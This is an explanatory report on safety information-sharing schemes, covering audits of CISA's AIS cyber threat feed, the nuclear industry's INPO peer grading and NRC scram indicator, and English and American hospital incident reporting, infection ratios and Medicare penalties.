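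Even the 93% fall is uncertain, because the Inspector General could not validate the 2020 count it starts from. CISA staff had no direct access to the databases, having lost the dashboard that produced such reports in 2018. Their two diagrams of how data moved through the archive also contradicted each other. The decline from 2021 to 2022 is almost as steep and does not depend on the 2020 count.

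### Context and false alarms

For the 2020 review, auditors asked 17 participants about quality. Eleven said the indicators lacked the context they needed to choose a response, and six had to add information from other sources. Five called the programme effective or helpful. Some participants found the data useful even though they did not think its quality was high.

Two years later, the eight organisations that auditors interviewed said most of the indicators still lacked enough context. Some were false positives, meaning harmless addresses or files that participants' security tools treated as threats. Blocking a harmless address can interrupt legitimate work, and repeated errors make people distrust the feed. If 1% of ten million indicators were wrong, participants would receive 100,000 bad ones. Larger organisations can filter out doubtful indicators, but small ones may lack the expertise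 or software.

CISA improved its list of known harmless items, so that fewer of them reached participants. In March 2022 it released AIS 2.0, which added fields for context and an "opinion score" showing whether CISA could corroborate an indicator from other sources. Participants can use the score to decide which indicators to act on first.

By the 2025 review, CISA officials said participants worried less about volume than about finding indicators relevant to their own industry. Some avoided uncategorised data because their equipment could hold only a limited number of indicators. A smaller, better-labelled feed would be more useful to them.

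Only 10 of the 135 organisations that the auditors approached in that review gave feedback, and none of the 25 federal bodies did. The respondents called AIS useful and effective, but organisations that valued the service were probably more likely to answer, so this is weak evidence that the quality problem had gone away.

### Spending records and missing measures

In 2024 the Inspector General found that CISA could not identify what it had spent on AIS. The agency reported spending $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022, but had no detailed breakdown. By 2025 it could report that AIS cost an average of $1 million a month to operate.

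That figure allows a rough calculation of unit costs, which are as misleading as volume. If the service cost $12 million in both 2023 and 2024, the cost per indicator fell from about $11.40 to $1.17, but almost all of that drop came from one new contributor. The cost per participant in 2024 was about $114,000. Neither measure reflects the benefit, because nobody measured how many attacks the indicators helped to stop.

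The Inspector General's reviews made 11 recommendations between 2020 and 2025. CISA agreed with all of them:

| Review | Recommendation | CISA's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Encourage participants to contribute | Discussions with participants and new submission guidance | Open until the 2022 review replaced it |
| 2020 | Help speed up technical standards for the upgrade | Standards published; asked auditors to close the recommendation | Closed in March 2022 |
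| 2020 | Expand outreach and training | Working groups and an updated website | Open until the 2022 review replaced it |
| 2020 | Hire staff | Temporary contractors | Open until the 2022 review replaced it |
| 2022 | Verify the number of indicators | Pointed to the new opinion score | Auditors rejected the reply as unresponsive |
| 2022 | Encourage compliance with sharing agreements | Published a submission guide | Closed |
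| 2022 | Finish AIS 2.0 | Finished it in March 2022 | Closed |
| 2022 | Give priority to hiring staff | Added contractors and promised a longer-term approach by January 2023 | Open when the review appeared |
| 2024 | Create a recruitment strategy with performance metrics | Commissioned an evaluation, due in July 2025 | Open in September 2025 |
| 2024 | Document future costs | Promised a spending plan by December 2024 | Closed by September 2025 |
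| 2025 | Evaluate AIS and decide whether to keep it | Promised an evaluation by June 2026 | Open when the review appeared |

Some replies did not address the problem. An opinion score can help a participant judge an indicator, but it does not measure how many indicators the service distributed. CISA's 2024 reply also omitted the performance metrics the auditors had asked for.

Closing a recommendation was also a poor sign of progress. A 2017 review recommended better outreach, and auditors closed that recommendation in October 2018 after the department wrote a strategy, held webinars and set up a steering committee. They asked for more outreach again in 2020 and for a recruitment strategy in 2024. The checks covered what CISA had done, not whether organisations joined, contributed or stayed.

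Broader government reviews were more favourable. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines findings from the inspectors general of seven departments and agencies, concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. The previous joint report, according to MeriTalk, reached the same conclusion about 2021 and 2022, when AIS volume collapsed. These reports also cover classified systems, emails, written reports and meetings, so sharing could have improved outside AIS. They mainly check whether agencies followed the law's procedures. The 2025 report also found that the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not use AIS to receive indicators.

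### Did the 2024 review misdescribe the programme?

SANS's commentary made three main objections to the review: that it blamed falling participation on poor financial records, that it treated AIS as CISA's only way of sharing threats with companies in real time, and that it measured the quantity of data but not whether the data prevented attacks.

The passages that The Record quotes attribute falling participation to the lack of an outreach strategy and describe the missing cost data as a separate failing, so the objection about financial records does not fit them.

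The claim about a sole mechanism is also too strong. SANS itself acknowledges that the review described AIS as one of several information-sharing capabilities and named another, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which handled classified data. However, the auditors did conclude that the decline in AIS had impeded CISA's ability to share threats in real time. That conclusion needed evidence about the other channels, since companies might have received the same warnings through them. (CISA closed Enhanced Cybersecurity Services in December 2023, so it could not have made up for any later loss.)

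SANS's argument is strongest on effectiveness. The Inspector General had not always relied on volume, since earlier reviews also examined context and false positives. But the performance metrics requested in 2024 concerned recruiting and retaining participants, and a service could meet such targets without preventing an attack. The 2025 review had the same problem. It credited the higher indicator count with improving real-time sharing, even though it warned that most of the increase came from one company.

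SANS accepted that the drop in volume was real. Its criticism does not show whether the nine million lost indicators were valuable. Judging their value would require records of which indicators participants used, which of those matched real attacks and how many caused false alarms.

### The law and the service in late 2026

The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and its protections lapsed during the government shutdown that began the next day. Congress restored them until 30 January 2026, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* describes. The protections lapsed again for a few days before the president signed another extension on 3 February. That extension was retroactive to the original expiry date and ran to the end of September 2026.

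Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. This is poor evidence that companies do not need the protections, because the lapse was short and they could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law. A permanent expiry might affect them quite differently.

In September 2026 Congress extended the Act again in a temporary spending measure. The protections now run until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) attributes the lack of a longer renewal to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants to address free-speech concerns.

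CISA's evaluation of AIS has also been delayed. The agency first promised recommendations by 31 July 2025. When auditors asked about the service's future later that year, officials could produce only an outline that senior leaders had not approved. CISA then promised to finish evaluating costs and benefits by 30 June 2026, and to present the findings to its leadership if the Act was not renewed. It does not appear to have published a result. In its last clear public statement about AIS, in September 2025, the agency said it had no immediate or near-term plans to discontinue the service. Officials intended to make it part of a wider platform that would also carry commercial threat data.

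The government has opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage the clearinghouse, which validates reports and removes duplicates. Those checks address two of the weaknesses in AIS. Industry groups told Congress that the administration considers Gold Eagle dependent on the 2015 Act's protections, so another lapse could affect it too.

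The House has passed a bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and require the government to maintain a capability for sharing indicators in real time. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations urged congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the extension in the final defence bill, and that the Senate had not yet begun debating its own version.

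## Nuclear operators: peer ratings that affect insurance costs

American nuclear operators have a stricter arrangement than participants in the cyber threat feed, who could ignore what they received without anyone checking. The operators all belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit funded by their dues. INPO circulates lessons from each plant to the others, sends inspectors to see how well each plant is run, and gives each plant a confidential grade that affects what its operator pays for insurance.

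### Why the operators founded it

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny called for strict regulation but also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months after the commission reported.

Nuclear operators had a lot of money at stake. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a presentation by a retired admiral who had run INPO, reports that utilities ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978. They cancelled 97 plants and lost billions of dollars in capital. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every operator, including the careful ones.

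Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the first in-depth account of what followed the accident, and it draws on well over a hundred interviews. He found that safety practice had been appalling before the accident, when utilities kept largely to themselves. Ellis attributes the change partly to the shared crisis and partly to one strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and he lists an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

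### From plant visit to grade

As of 2010, INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more weeks writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how the plant learned from events elsewhere.

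Plants know the criteria beforehand, and Ellis calls the inspection an "open book quiz". However, INPO avoids checklists, which makes it harder for a plant to raise its grade by ticking boxes, the behaviour Goodhart's law would lead us to expect.

After a visit, INPO removes the plant's name from any lesson that could help other plants and posts the lesson on a private website. The inspected plant must write down how it will fix its problems. A weak plant gets closer attention and practical help, sometimes including staff from other utilities. The inspectors also take home what they have seen, so some information is shared without a database.

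INPO is expensive to run. In 2010 it had about 400 employees, paid them salaries comparable to the industry's, and had a budget of $99 million. Dues rise with the number of reactors an operator owns, and they averaged about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors.

Grades run from 1, the best, to 5:

| Grade | Share of sites, about 2010 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Public congratulations within the industry and lower insurance premiums |
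| 2 | 40 to 50% | A plan to correct any problems |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15% | Closer attention; for a 4, the chief executive must explain the result to the others on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Shutdown |

INPO's president announces all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room at their annual conference. At the larger dinner, INPO names only the sites that received a 1, the top grade. The other guests can work out which sites missed it, but not whether a site received a 2 or a 4.

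### The insurer and the threat of losing cover

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it insures. It covers on-site losses, such as property damage, decontamination and interruptions to power production. Its staff may visit INPO at least once a year to read the grades but cannot take copies. Sites with top grades pay lower premiums than sites with poor grades.

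Ellis lists insurance rates among INPO's tools for holding operators to account, but does not say how large the discount is. This makes it hard to say whether a chief executive cares more about the premium or about explaining a 4 rating to 25 peers.

The possibility of losing insurance altogether matters more. NEIL requires operators to be active INPO members. An operator that leaves must promptly tell NEIL and show how it will obtain equivalent oversight. By 2010 none had tried, and NEIL's board would probably have discussed withdrawing cover if one had. Expulsion is a serious threat because operators have almost no other insurer to turn to. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes the ratings agency AM Best as saying that NEIL essentially underwrites all property insurance for American nuclear utilities.

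INPO first showed its power at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including staff asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the response of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. INPO's concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned Philadelphia Electric's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The peer pressure worked, but it took more than three years and needed a regulator with the power to close the plant.

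### Counting emergency shutdowns

The NRC publishes scores of its own. Operators submit the data every quarter, and the NRC sends inspectors to verify it. One score counts scrams, which are rapid shutdowns of a reactor, usually by inserting control rods to stop the chain reaction. The trade association for the industry, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), sets out the calculation in a manual that it developed with NRC staff, NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013):

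score = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000) / (hours critical in the same quarters)

A reactor is critical while it sustains a chain reaction. A reactor that is available 80% of the time is critical for about 7,000 hours a year, so the score is roughly the number of scrams in a year of operation. Scrams that are part of a planned test do not count.

A score up to 3.0 is green, above 3.0 is white, above 6.0 is yellow and above 25.0 is red. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* explains that the regulator set the line between green and white at a score that 95% of reactors had historically done better than. A white score therefore shows that a reactor is unusual, but not necessarily dangerous. The higher thresholds mostly reflect risk.

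NEI gives figures for a sample reactor. Over four quarters it had two scrams in 7,456 critical hours:

2 × 7,000 / 7,456 = 1.9, which is green.

Six months later the four-quarter total had risen to five scrams in 8,568 hours:

5 × 7,000 / 8,568 = 4.1, which is white.

The score becomes unstable when a reactor has run for relatively few hours, perhaps after a long repair. One scram adds 0.8 to the score of a reactor with 8,500 critical hours, which would need four scrams to turn white, but it adds 3.5 for a reactor with 2,000 hours, enough to turn it white. If both reactors have the same true rate of one scram per 7,000 hours, and scrams are independent, the first has about a 3.5% chance of a white score and the second about a 25% chance.

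For this reason, the regulator shows no score for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the past four quarters, although the operator must still report the data. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) notes that below this level a single shutdown can push the score over the threshold. The exact figure is 2,333 hours, so the rule leaves a small margin. Scores just above the cut-off are still unreliable, since two scrams in 2,500 hours give a score of 5.6.

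### Manual shutdowns

The indicator counts scrams started by human operators as well as those started by automatic systems. On 13 March 2000, less than three weeks before the NRC was due to launch its new oversight process, NEI asked the NRC to leave out the manual ones. An operator who sees a serious fault should shut the reactor down at once, but has a reason to wait if the shutdown will count against the plant.

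The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) records the commissioners' reactions. Jeffrey Merrifield was surprised, because he had raised the matter about a year earlier and heard no such concern from NEI, the NRC's staff or the Union of Concerned Scientists. Chairman Richard Meserve said that every scram indicates a challenge to the safety systems, and that adjusting the thresholds so late would be difficult. Nils Diaz had warned for several years against restricting operators' safety actions by counting them, and wanted more attention to what caused the operator to act. All five commissioners nevertheless kept manual scrams in the indicator for the launch, with a review to follow.

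The industry proposed instead to count any unplanned shutdown that took a reactor from critical to shut down within 15 minutes, however it was done. Volunteers tested this at 21 reactors for six months from October 2000, and the old and new indicators captured the same eight events. The NRC (2002) then examined all 92 scrams the industry reported in 2000 and found 13 that the new indicator would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have captured six of them, but the working group could not find one for the other seven.

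The replacement also failed to solve the original problem, since a quick manual shutdown would still have counted. The regulator kept the old indicator, which still includes both automatic and manual scrams (Riti, 2026, *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*).

This evidence does not show whether operators hesitate. Eight events are too few to tell, and the trial compared two ways of counting without examining how operators made decisions. But there is reason to expect a small effect, because an automatic scram counts as much as a manual one, so waiting protects the score only if the reactor recovers without a scram. Excluding manual scrams would have let operators game the score in another way, by scramming the reactor manually when they saw an automatic scram coming. This would be safe for the reactor, but the indicator would no longer include the event.

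The trial exposed a clearer fault in a second indicator, for scrams in which the plant also lost its normal means of removing heat. Two such events occurred at the test plants, and neither was counted under the existing guidance, although both should have been. The NRC revised the definition and later replaced the indicator with one for "scrams with complications". The new indicator is also confusing; Riti, writing for NEI, reports that it accounted for four of the eight formal requests for clarification since 2022, and proposes abolishing it because the main indicator already counts every scram.

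### Did the arrangement make plants safer?

American plants have improved greatly since INPO began. By 2010 automatic scrams were much rarer and collective radiation exposure was about a sixth of its level in the 1980s. Plants also became more dependable. Ellis shows that from 2007 to 2014 the median reactor could supply about 91 or 92% of its maximum output.

INPO's share of the credit is uncertain because all the operators joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Regulation also changed at the same time. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes how, after Three Mile Island, the NRC set up its own inquiry and a task force to suggest changes to basic plant safety policy. Operators were responding to both the NRC and INPO, often on the same subjects, such as training.

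Restructuring is another possible explanation. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that sold power at market prices took over some of the plants. The owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue each day the reactor is idle, and so has good reason to prevent scrams whatever grade INPO gives. But these changes came too late to explain improvements in INPO's first fifteen years or so.

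The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. American reactors accumulated roughly 3,000 reactor-years of operation in the three decades after the accident. A risk of one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years would be unacceptably high, since 104 reactors would then average a meltdown about every ten years. Yet even at that risk, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none over those three decades.

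Rees makes a good case that INPO changed how managers behaved, and the Peach Bottom case supports him. But neither his work nor that case can show how much of the national improvement would have happened without INPO. A stronger test would compare plants that narrowly received a poor grade with similar plants that narrowly avoided one. Tracking only the recovery of poorly graded plants would not be enough, because some of them had a bad year and would have improved without help. Outside researchers cannot compare plants on either side of a poor grade without access to the grades.

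### The case against secrecy

If 10 to 15% of the 66 sites were rated 3 or 4, there were seven to ten such sites, and people living nearby could not find out which. Critics have also accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and have asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. INPO first reported serious problems at Peach Bottom years before the management changed.

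Defenders of confidentiality can reply that operators speak more freely to inspectors when the grades stay private. People who can force a change still learn about poor performance, because the chief executives and the insurer see the grades, and INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The public can also consult the NRC's own scores and inspection findings.

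This is a reasonable defence of keeping inspection reports private, but the public scores are a poor substitute for the grades. The scram indicator is designed so that most reactors score green, so a plant that INPO grades 3 may look the same as one it grades 1. Without naming any sites, INPO could publish how many hold each grade every year and how long the weak ones take to improve, so that outsiders could at least see whether poor performers remain poor.

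### Why offshore drilling would need a different version

After BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, a national commission considered whether oil companies should create their own INPO. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reports that the commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, favoured a similar body with very strong government backing, and that the commission considered passing the body's project evaluations to insurers and regulators. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that Ellis and an earlier INPO chief, Zack Pate, told the commission that self-regulation had transformed their industry.

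The commission's 2011 report recommended a safety institute for oil and gas, but with a different structure. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use few designs, whereas drilling rigs move between wells with different geology and vary more in their technology. Inspectors would therefore find it harder to apply one standard to rigs, and they might see trade secrets that competitors want. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* adds that joint action by oil executives raises antitrust concerns that apply less to regulated utilities. Ellis similarly says INPO is hard to copy because utilities mostly served separate regions, competed less and had no intellectual property concerns.

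The commission also thought the oil industry was more fragmented than the nuclear industry. This objection is less persuasive, because nuclear utilities had been fragmented too until Three Mile Island gave them a common interest. The government also controls the offshore leases, so it could make membership of the institute a condition of access for drillers.

The commission wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry and had opposed stronger safety rules. It suggested that companies report their audit scores to their boards and insurers. It also insisted on continued government oversight, citing the electricity companies' voluntary plan for managing coal ash, which had replaced federal regulation. In 2008 a dam holding the ash failed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of it.

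## Hospitals: reporting rates, financial penalties and small providers

English hospitals have had less privacy than American nuclear operators, which keep their INPO grades to themselves. From 2003 the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) gathered reports of safety incidents from the National Health Service (NHS), and the public could see how often each hospital trust reported. The American government goes further by cutting payments from Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people, to the hospitals with the worst records on infections and other harm.

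### Reporting rates in England

A nurse who noticed a wrong dose would normally report it to her own hospital. *Patient Safety Incidents Involving Sick Children in Primary Care* describes how hospital staff analysed the report, removed identifying details and sent it in a batch to the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS). She could also report directly to the NRLS online. Each report had fixed fields, such as the patient's age and the degree of harm, and free text in which she could explain what happened and how to prevent it.

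The operator used these reports to issue national warnings and spread solutions. Donaldson, Panesar and Darzi (2014) also used them in *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England*, sorting reports of deaths between 2010 and 2012 to find the kinds of cases in which hospitals might do better.

The published reporting rate was the number of reports per 100 admissions. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) report in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* that the Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals, examined these rates when it assessed safety. A major inquiry into serious failings at one hospital was surprised that such comparisons were not already routine. But a high rate could mean either that a hospital was less safe or that its staff were more open about incidents.

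Reporting habits strongly affect the national totals. Acute hospitals sent 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million in a single year by 2013. Staff were plainly getting used to a new system, so the increase does not show that hospitals became that much more dangerous. A regulator comparing two hospitals in the same year has no such obvious clue to whether a difference in their counts reflects safety or reporting habits.

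Most harm to patients was never reported to the NRLS. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 review of case notes, which found that the NRLS had captured only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. Reporting was only a little better in American hospitals, where federal inspectors found in 2012 that hospitals' own systems captured 14% of the adverse events that Medicare patients suffered.

The NHS has replaced the National Reporting and Learning System with a service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. A new service can make reporting easier, but its reporting rates will be just as hard to interpret if reporting habits still differ between hospitals.

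### Comparing reporting rates with other measures of safety

Howell and colleagues tested whether a hospital's reporting rate shows how safe it is. They had 5,879,954 reports from 148 acute hospital trusts, covering January 2003 to May 2013. About 70% described incidents that did no harm. Using the 399,751 reports from 2011, they compared each trust's reporting rate with its death rate, patient survey score, legal claims, size and staffing. The median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions that year.

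They expected better hospitals to report more, so trusts with high reporting rates should have had fewer unexpected deaths, happier patients and fewer claims. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A p-value below 0.05 is usually taken to mean that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a correlation.

| Measure | Correlation with reporting rate | p-value |
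|---|---|---|
| Risk-adjusted deaths | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patient survey score | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Legal claims per bed | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Staff had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Staff had reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| Staff say the trust tells them about incidents | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Staff say they hear what changed after reports | 0.20 | 0.02 |
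| Staff say the trust keeps reports confidential | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved | −0.18 | 0.03 |

The reporting rate had no clear relationship with deaths or patient satisfaction, but it was related to how staff said their employer treated reports. It was also higher where more staff said they had reported an incident, though not clearly higher where more said they had seen one. We would expect this pattern if the rate mainly reflects willingness to report. However, the relationships are weak. The strongest, a correlation of 0.26, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in trusts' rankings.

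The rate could still contain information about danger despite a correlation near zero. Some trusts may report a lot because they have many incidents and others because they are open, and the two effects could cancel out. Howell and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure of deaths is only weakly related to avoidable deaths. But a regulator cannot separate the two effects by looking at the rate, so the study still undermines the use of the rate as a safety score.

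The study is poor evidence that candour prevents legal claims. Neither the correlation above nor a model that adjusts for other factors (p = 0.49) shows a significant relationship between reporting and claims, although the paper concludes that hospitals with more reports had fewer claims. The tables do show more claims at trusts that reported more incidents causing harm. The paper describes this relationship as negative in one passage and positive in another, where it suggests that staff may report harm when they expect a lawsuit.

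Some comparisons between groups of staff are also based on limited data. The odds of reporting a death were about three times as high for doctors as for other staff, but only 16% of reports recorded the reporter's job. Reports of harmless incidents were most likely to come from pharmacies. That may be because pharmacists check patients' medicines closely, or because more near misses happen there.

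Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess hospital safety. They proposed that hospitals concentrate on a short national list of precisely defined incidents, as Hong Kong's do, and that analysts make more use of the free text. A short list would also let an auditor check medical records for the listed incidents and estimate how many a hospital had missed.

### From confidential surveillance to Medicare payments

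The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the National Healthcare Safety Network, which pools data on infections that patients catch during care. Its infection surveillance began as a confidential service that hospitals used to compare themselves with national figures. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) later tied Medicare payments to the data.

HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Validated Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Data* (2017), a review by the health department's watchdog, sets out how the payments developed:

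- From fiscal year 2005, CMS reduced payments by 0.4 percentage points for hospitals that failed to submit quality data. In 2007 it raised the reduction to 2 points. Since 2015 the reduction has been a quarter of the annual increase for inflation in hospital costs.
- Hospitals came to report infections as part of this programme. They enter the data in CDC's network, CDC gives CMS the totals, and CMS publishes the results.
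- From fiscal year 2013, CMS used some of the published measures to raise or lower hospitals' payments.
- From fiscal year 2015, CMS also cut payments to the hospitals with the highest rates of hospital-acquired conditions.

Hospitals first lost money for not reporting, and later for what they reported. A hospital loses no money when a nurse records a doubtful infection in a confidential system, but under the later rules the same record could help push the hospital into the penalised group.

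CMS still penalises hospitals for not reporting data as well as for bad results. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, hospitals receive a 2.3% payment increase if they submit quality data and 1.5% if they do not, according to *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*. Both figures assume that the hospital also meets separate rules on electronic records. According to the California Hospital Association, a hospital that fails to submit data for one of the infection measures also gets the worst possible score for that measure, unless it has a waiver.

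### The standardised infection ratio

A large hospital with many patients in intensive care will have more infections than a small one, so CDC compares each hospital with a prediction for that hospital:

standardised infection ratio = observed infections / predicted infections

According to CDC's *SIR Model Explorer*, a statistical model predicts how many infections the hospital would have had if its rates had matched the national rates in 2022, after adjustment for risk. A ratio of 0.90 means 10% fewer infections than predicted.

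Predicted infections are a better denominator than admissions because they allow for some differences between hospitals, but the ratio of actual to predicted infections becomes unstable when the prediction is small. CDC doesn't compare facilities with fewer than 1.0 predicted infections. If a small hospital has 1.2 predicted infections for the year, one infection gives a ratio of 1 / 1.2 = 0.83, which looks better than average. Two give 2 / 1.2 = 1.67, which looks much worse. Even if the hospital's performance is average, it can't score 1.0, because that would require 1.2 infections.

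If infections occur independently, we can work out how often chance would produce each result:

| Infections | Ratio | Chance if the hospital is average | Chance if its true rate is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 36% | 22% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 22% | 26% |
| 3 or more | 2.50 or more | 12% | 43% |

A hospital of this size with an average infection risk has a 34% chance of a ratio of observed to predicted infections of at least 1.67. One with twice that risk has a 31% chance of looking better than average. By contrast, at a hospital with 60 predicted infections, one extra infection changes the ratio by less than 0.02. If that hospital had an average risk, its chance of a ratio of at least 1.67 would be below one in 100,000.

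CDC's *Talking Points Hospital Leadership* (2024) tells managers to check the p-value beside each ratio, and says that a value above 0.05 means the hospital's infections are not statistically different from the national estimate. The small hospital in this example would need at least four infections, a ratio of 3.33, for the difference to be significant. Even a year with no infections would not show that it was better than average.

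### How Medicare sets the 1% penalty

The Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program combines six measures. Five are infection ratios: bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into large veins), urinary infections from catheters, infections after colon surgery or abdominal hysterectomy, and infections with the bacteria MRSA and *Clostridium difficile*. The remaining measure is a composite of ten safety indicators that CMS calculates from hospitals' bills. CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition (HAC) Reduction Program*, a guide to the 2026 scoring, sets out the method:

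1. CMS limits extreme results. A hospital above the 95th percentile on a measure gets the 95th-percentile value, and one below the 5th percentile gets the 5th-percentile value.
2. It converts each result *x* to a score, *z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation. A positive score is worse than average.
3. It averages the scores, giving every available measure the same weight.
4. If a hospital's total is above the 75th percentile of all totals, CMS cuts its Medicare fee-for-service payments by 1% for the year.

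The guide follows an invented "Hospital A". Its ratio for surgical infections is 2.795, so CMS lowers it to the 95th-percentile value of 2.353. With a mean of 0.965 and a standard deviation of 0.7127, its score is

(2.353 − 0.965) / 0.7127 = 1.95.

This is a very bad result, but the hospital has only 0.112 times the predicted number of catheter infections, which gives a score of −1.85 and almost cancels it out. The hospital's total over six measures is −0.08, well below the penalty threshold of 0.33, so it is not penalised. Once its surgical infection ratio passes 2.353, further surgical infections would not worsen its score.

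The weighting has the opposite effect on a hospital with little data. If the small hospital above had only its surgical ratio to report, that measure would make up its entire total. With the guide's invented figures, one infection would give it a total of −0.18 and no penalty, while two would give it 0.98 and a penalty. If it receives $20 million a year from Medicare, the second infection costs it $200,000. With six measures, that infection would change its total by only about 0.2. CMS adjusts the rates in the composite for reliability, which gives small hospitals some protection, but it does not adjust the infection ratios this way.

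The penalty is also relative. CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* says that it applies to the worst-performing quarter, so roughly a quarter of hospitals lose money each year even if all of them improve. A hospital just inside that quarter loses the same 1% as the worst hospital. A relative penalty may also discourage sharing, since a hospital that helps another to improve makes its own rank slightly worse. This effect is tiny for any one of about 3,000 hospitals, but it could be serious in a pool of eight members that penalised the bottom two.

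CMS published the hospitals' results for fiscal year 2026 in March 2026. The Virginia Department of Health says the 1% penalty continues in fiscal year 2027, and the National Law Review reports that CMS added no new measures to the programme.

### Altered tests and overruled reports

In October 2015, a year after the penalty began, CDC and CMS jointly warned hospitals about three ways in which they might be distorting infection data. Staff at some hospitals had raised these concerns. All three involve cultures, the laboratory tests that identify an infection, or decisions about what to report:

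- Overculturing: the hospital tests patients who have no symptoms, often on admission. If an infection appears days later, it can point to an early positive result and claim that the patient arrived with it.
- Underculturing: the hospital discourages tests for patients who do have symptoms. Without a test there is no confirmed infection to report.
- Adjudication: a manager or senior doctor wrongly overrules the staff responsible for reporting, and the hospital leaves out an infection that meets the official definition.

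Overculturing is a form of reclassification, while the other two suppress incidents. Underculturing is an especially damaging form of gaming because it can harm patients as well as the data. Doctors lose information they need for treatment and may give a broad-spectrum antibiotic without knowing which infection they are treating, which encourages antibiotic resistance.

The HHS Office of Inspector General examined whether CMS would be likely to detect the practices. It did not measure how common they were, and the warning did not claim that they were widespread. For payment year 2016, CMS checked 400 randomly chosen hospitals and 49 targeted ones. It compared 26,940 medical records with the hospitals' data on treatment and reviewed 11,097 possible infections. Of the 449 hospitals, 443 passed.

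The pass rate of almost 99% is limited evidence of accurate reporting, because hospitals needed only about a 75% match between their data and the medical records. CMS also combined the infection and treatment results into one score, so accurate treatment data could partly make up for poor infection reports. CMS had targeted 49 hospitals, 25 of them because they had failed to report at least half of their infections in the previous check. Only one of the 49 failed this time. Perhaps the others had improved, but the test may have been easy to pass.

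The checks could also miss the practices in the joint warning. CMS chose cases from lists of culture results supplied by the hospitals. Infections missed through underculturing would not appear as positive results on these lists, and a hospital could also omit positive results. CMS checked the number of infections but not the number of days on which patients had central lines, which is used to calculate the predicted number of infections. A hospital that overstated those days would get a lower ratio even if it reported every infection.

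CMS staff had identified 96 hospitals with unusual data patterns but did not select any of them on that basis. They gave priority to hospitals that had missed half of their infections. CMS chose 49 hospitals and could have targeted up to 200, so it had room for all 96. The Inspector General suggested, for example, looking for hospitals that reported an abnormal share of infections as present on admission. That would be a good way to find overculturing, although a hospital that admits many patients from nursing homes could legitimately show the same pattern.

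To look for such patterns, CMS needed records for individual patients, but CDC was giving it only totals. CDC was willing to share the records if CMS analysts first signed confidentiality agreements. CMS also lacked the computing capacity to store the data safely. It agreed with the Inspector General's recommendation to make better use of analytics.

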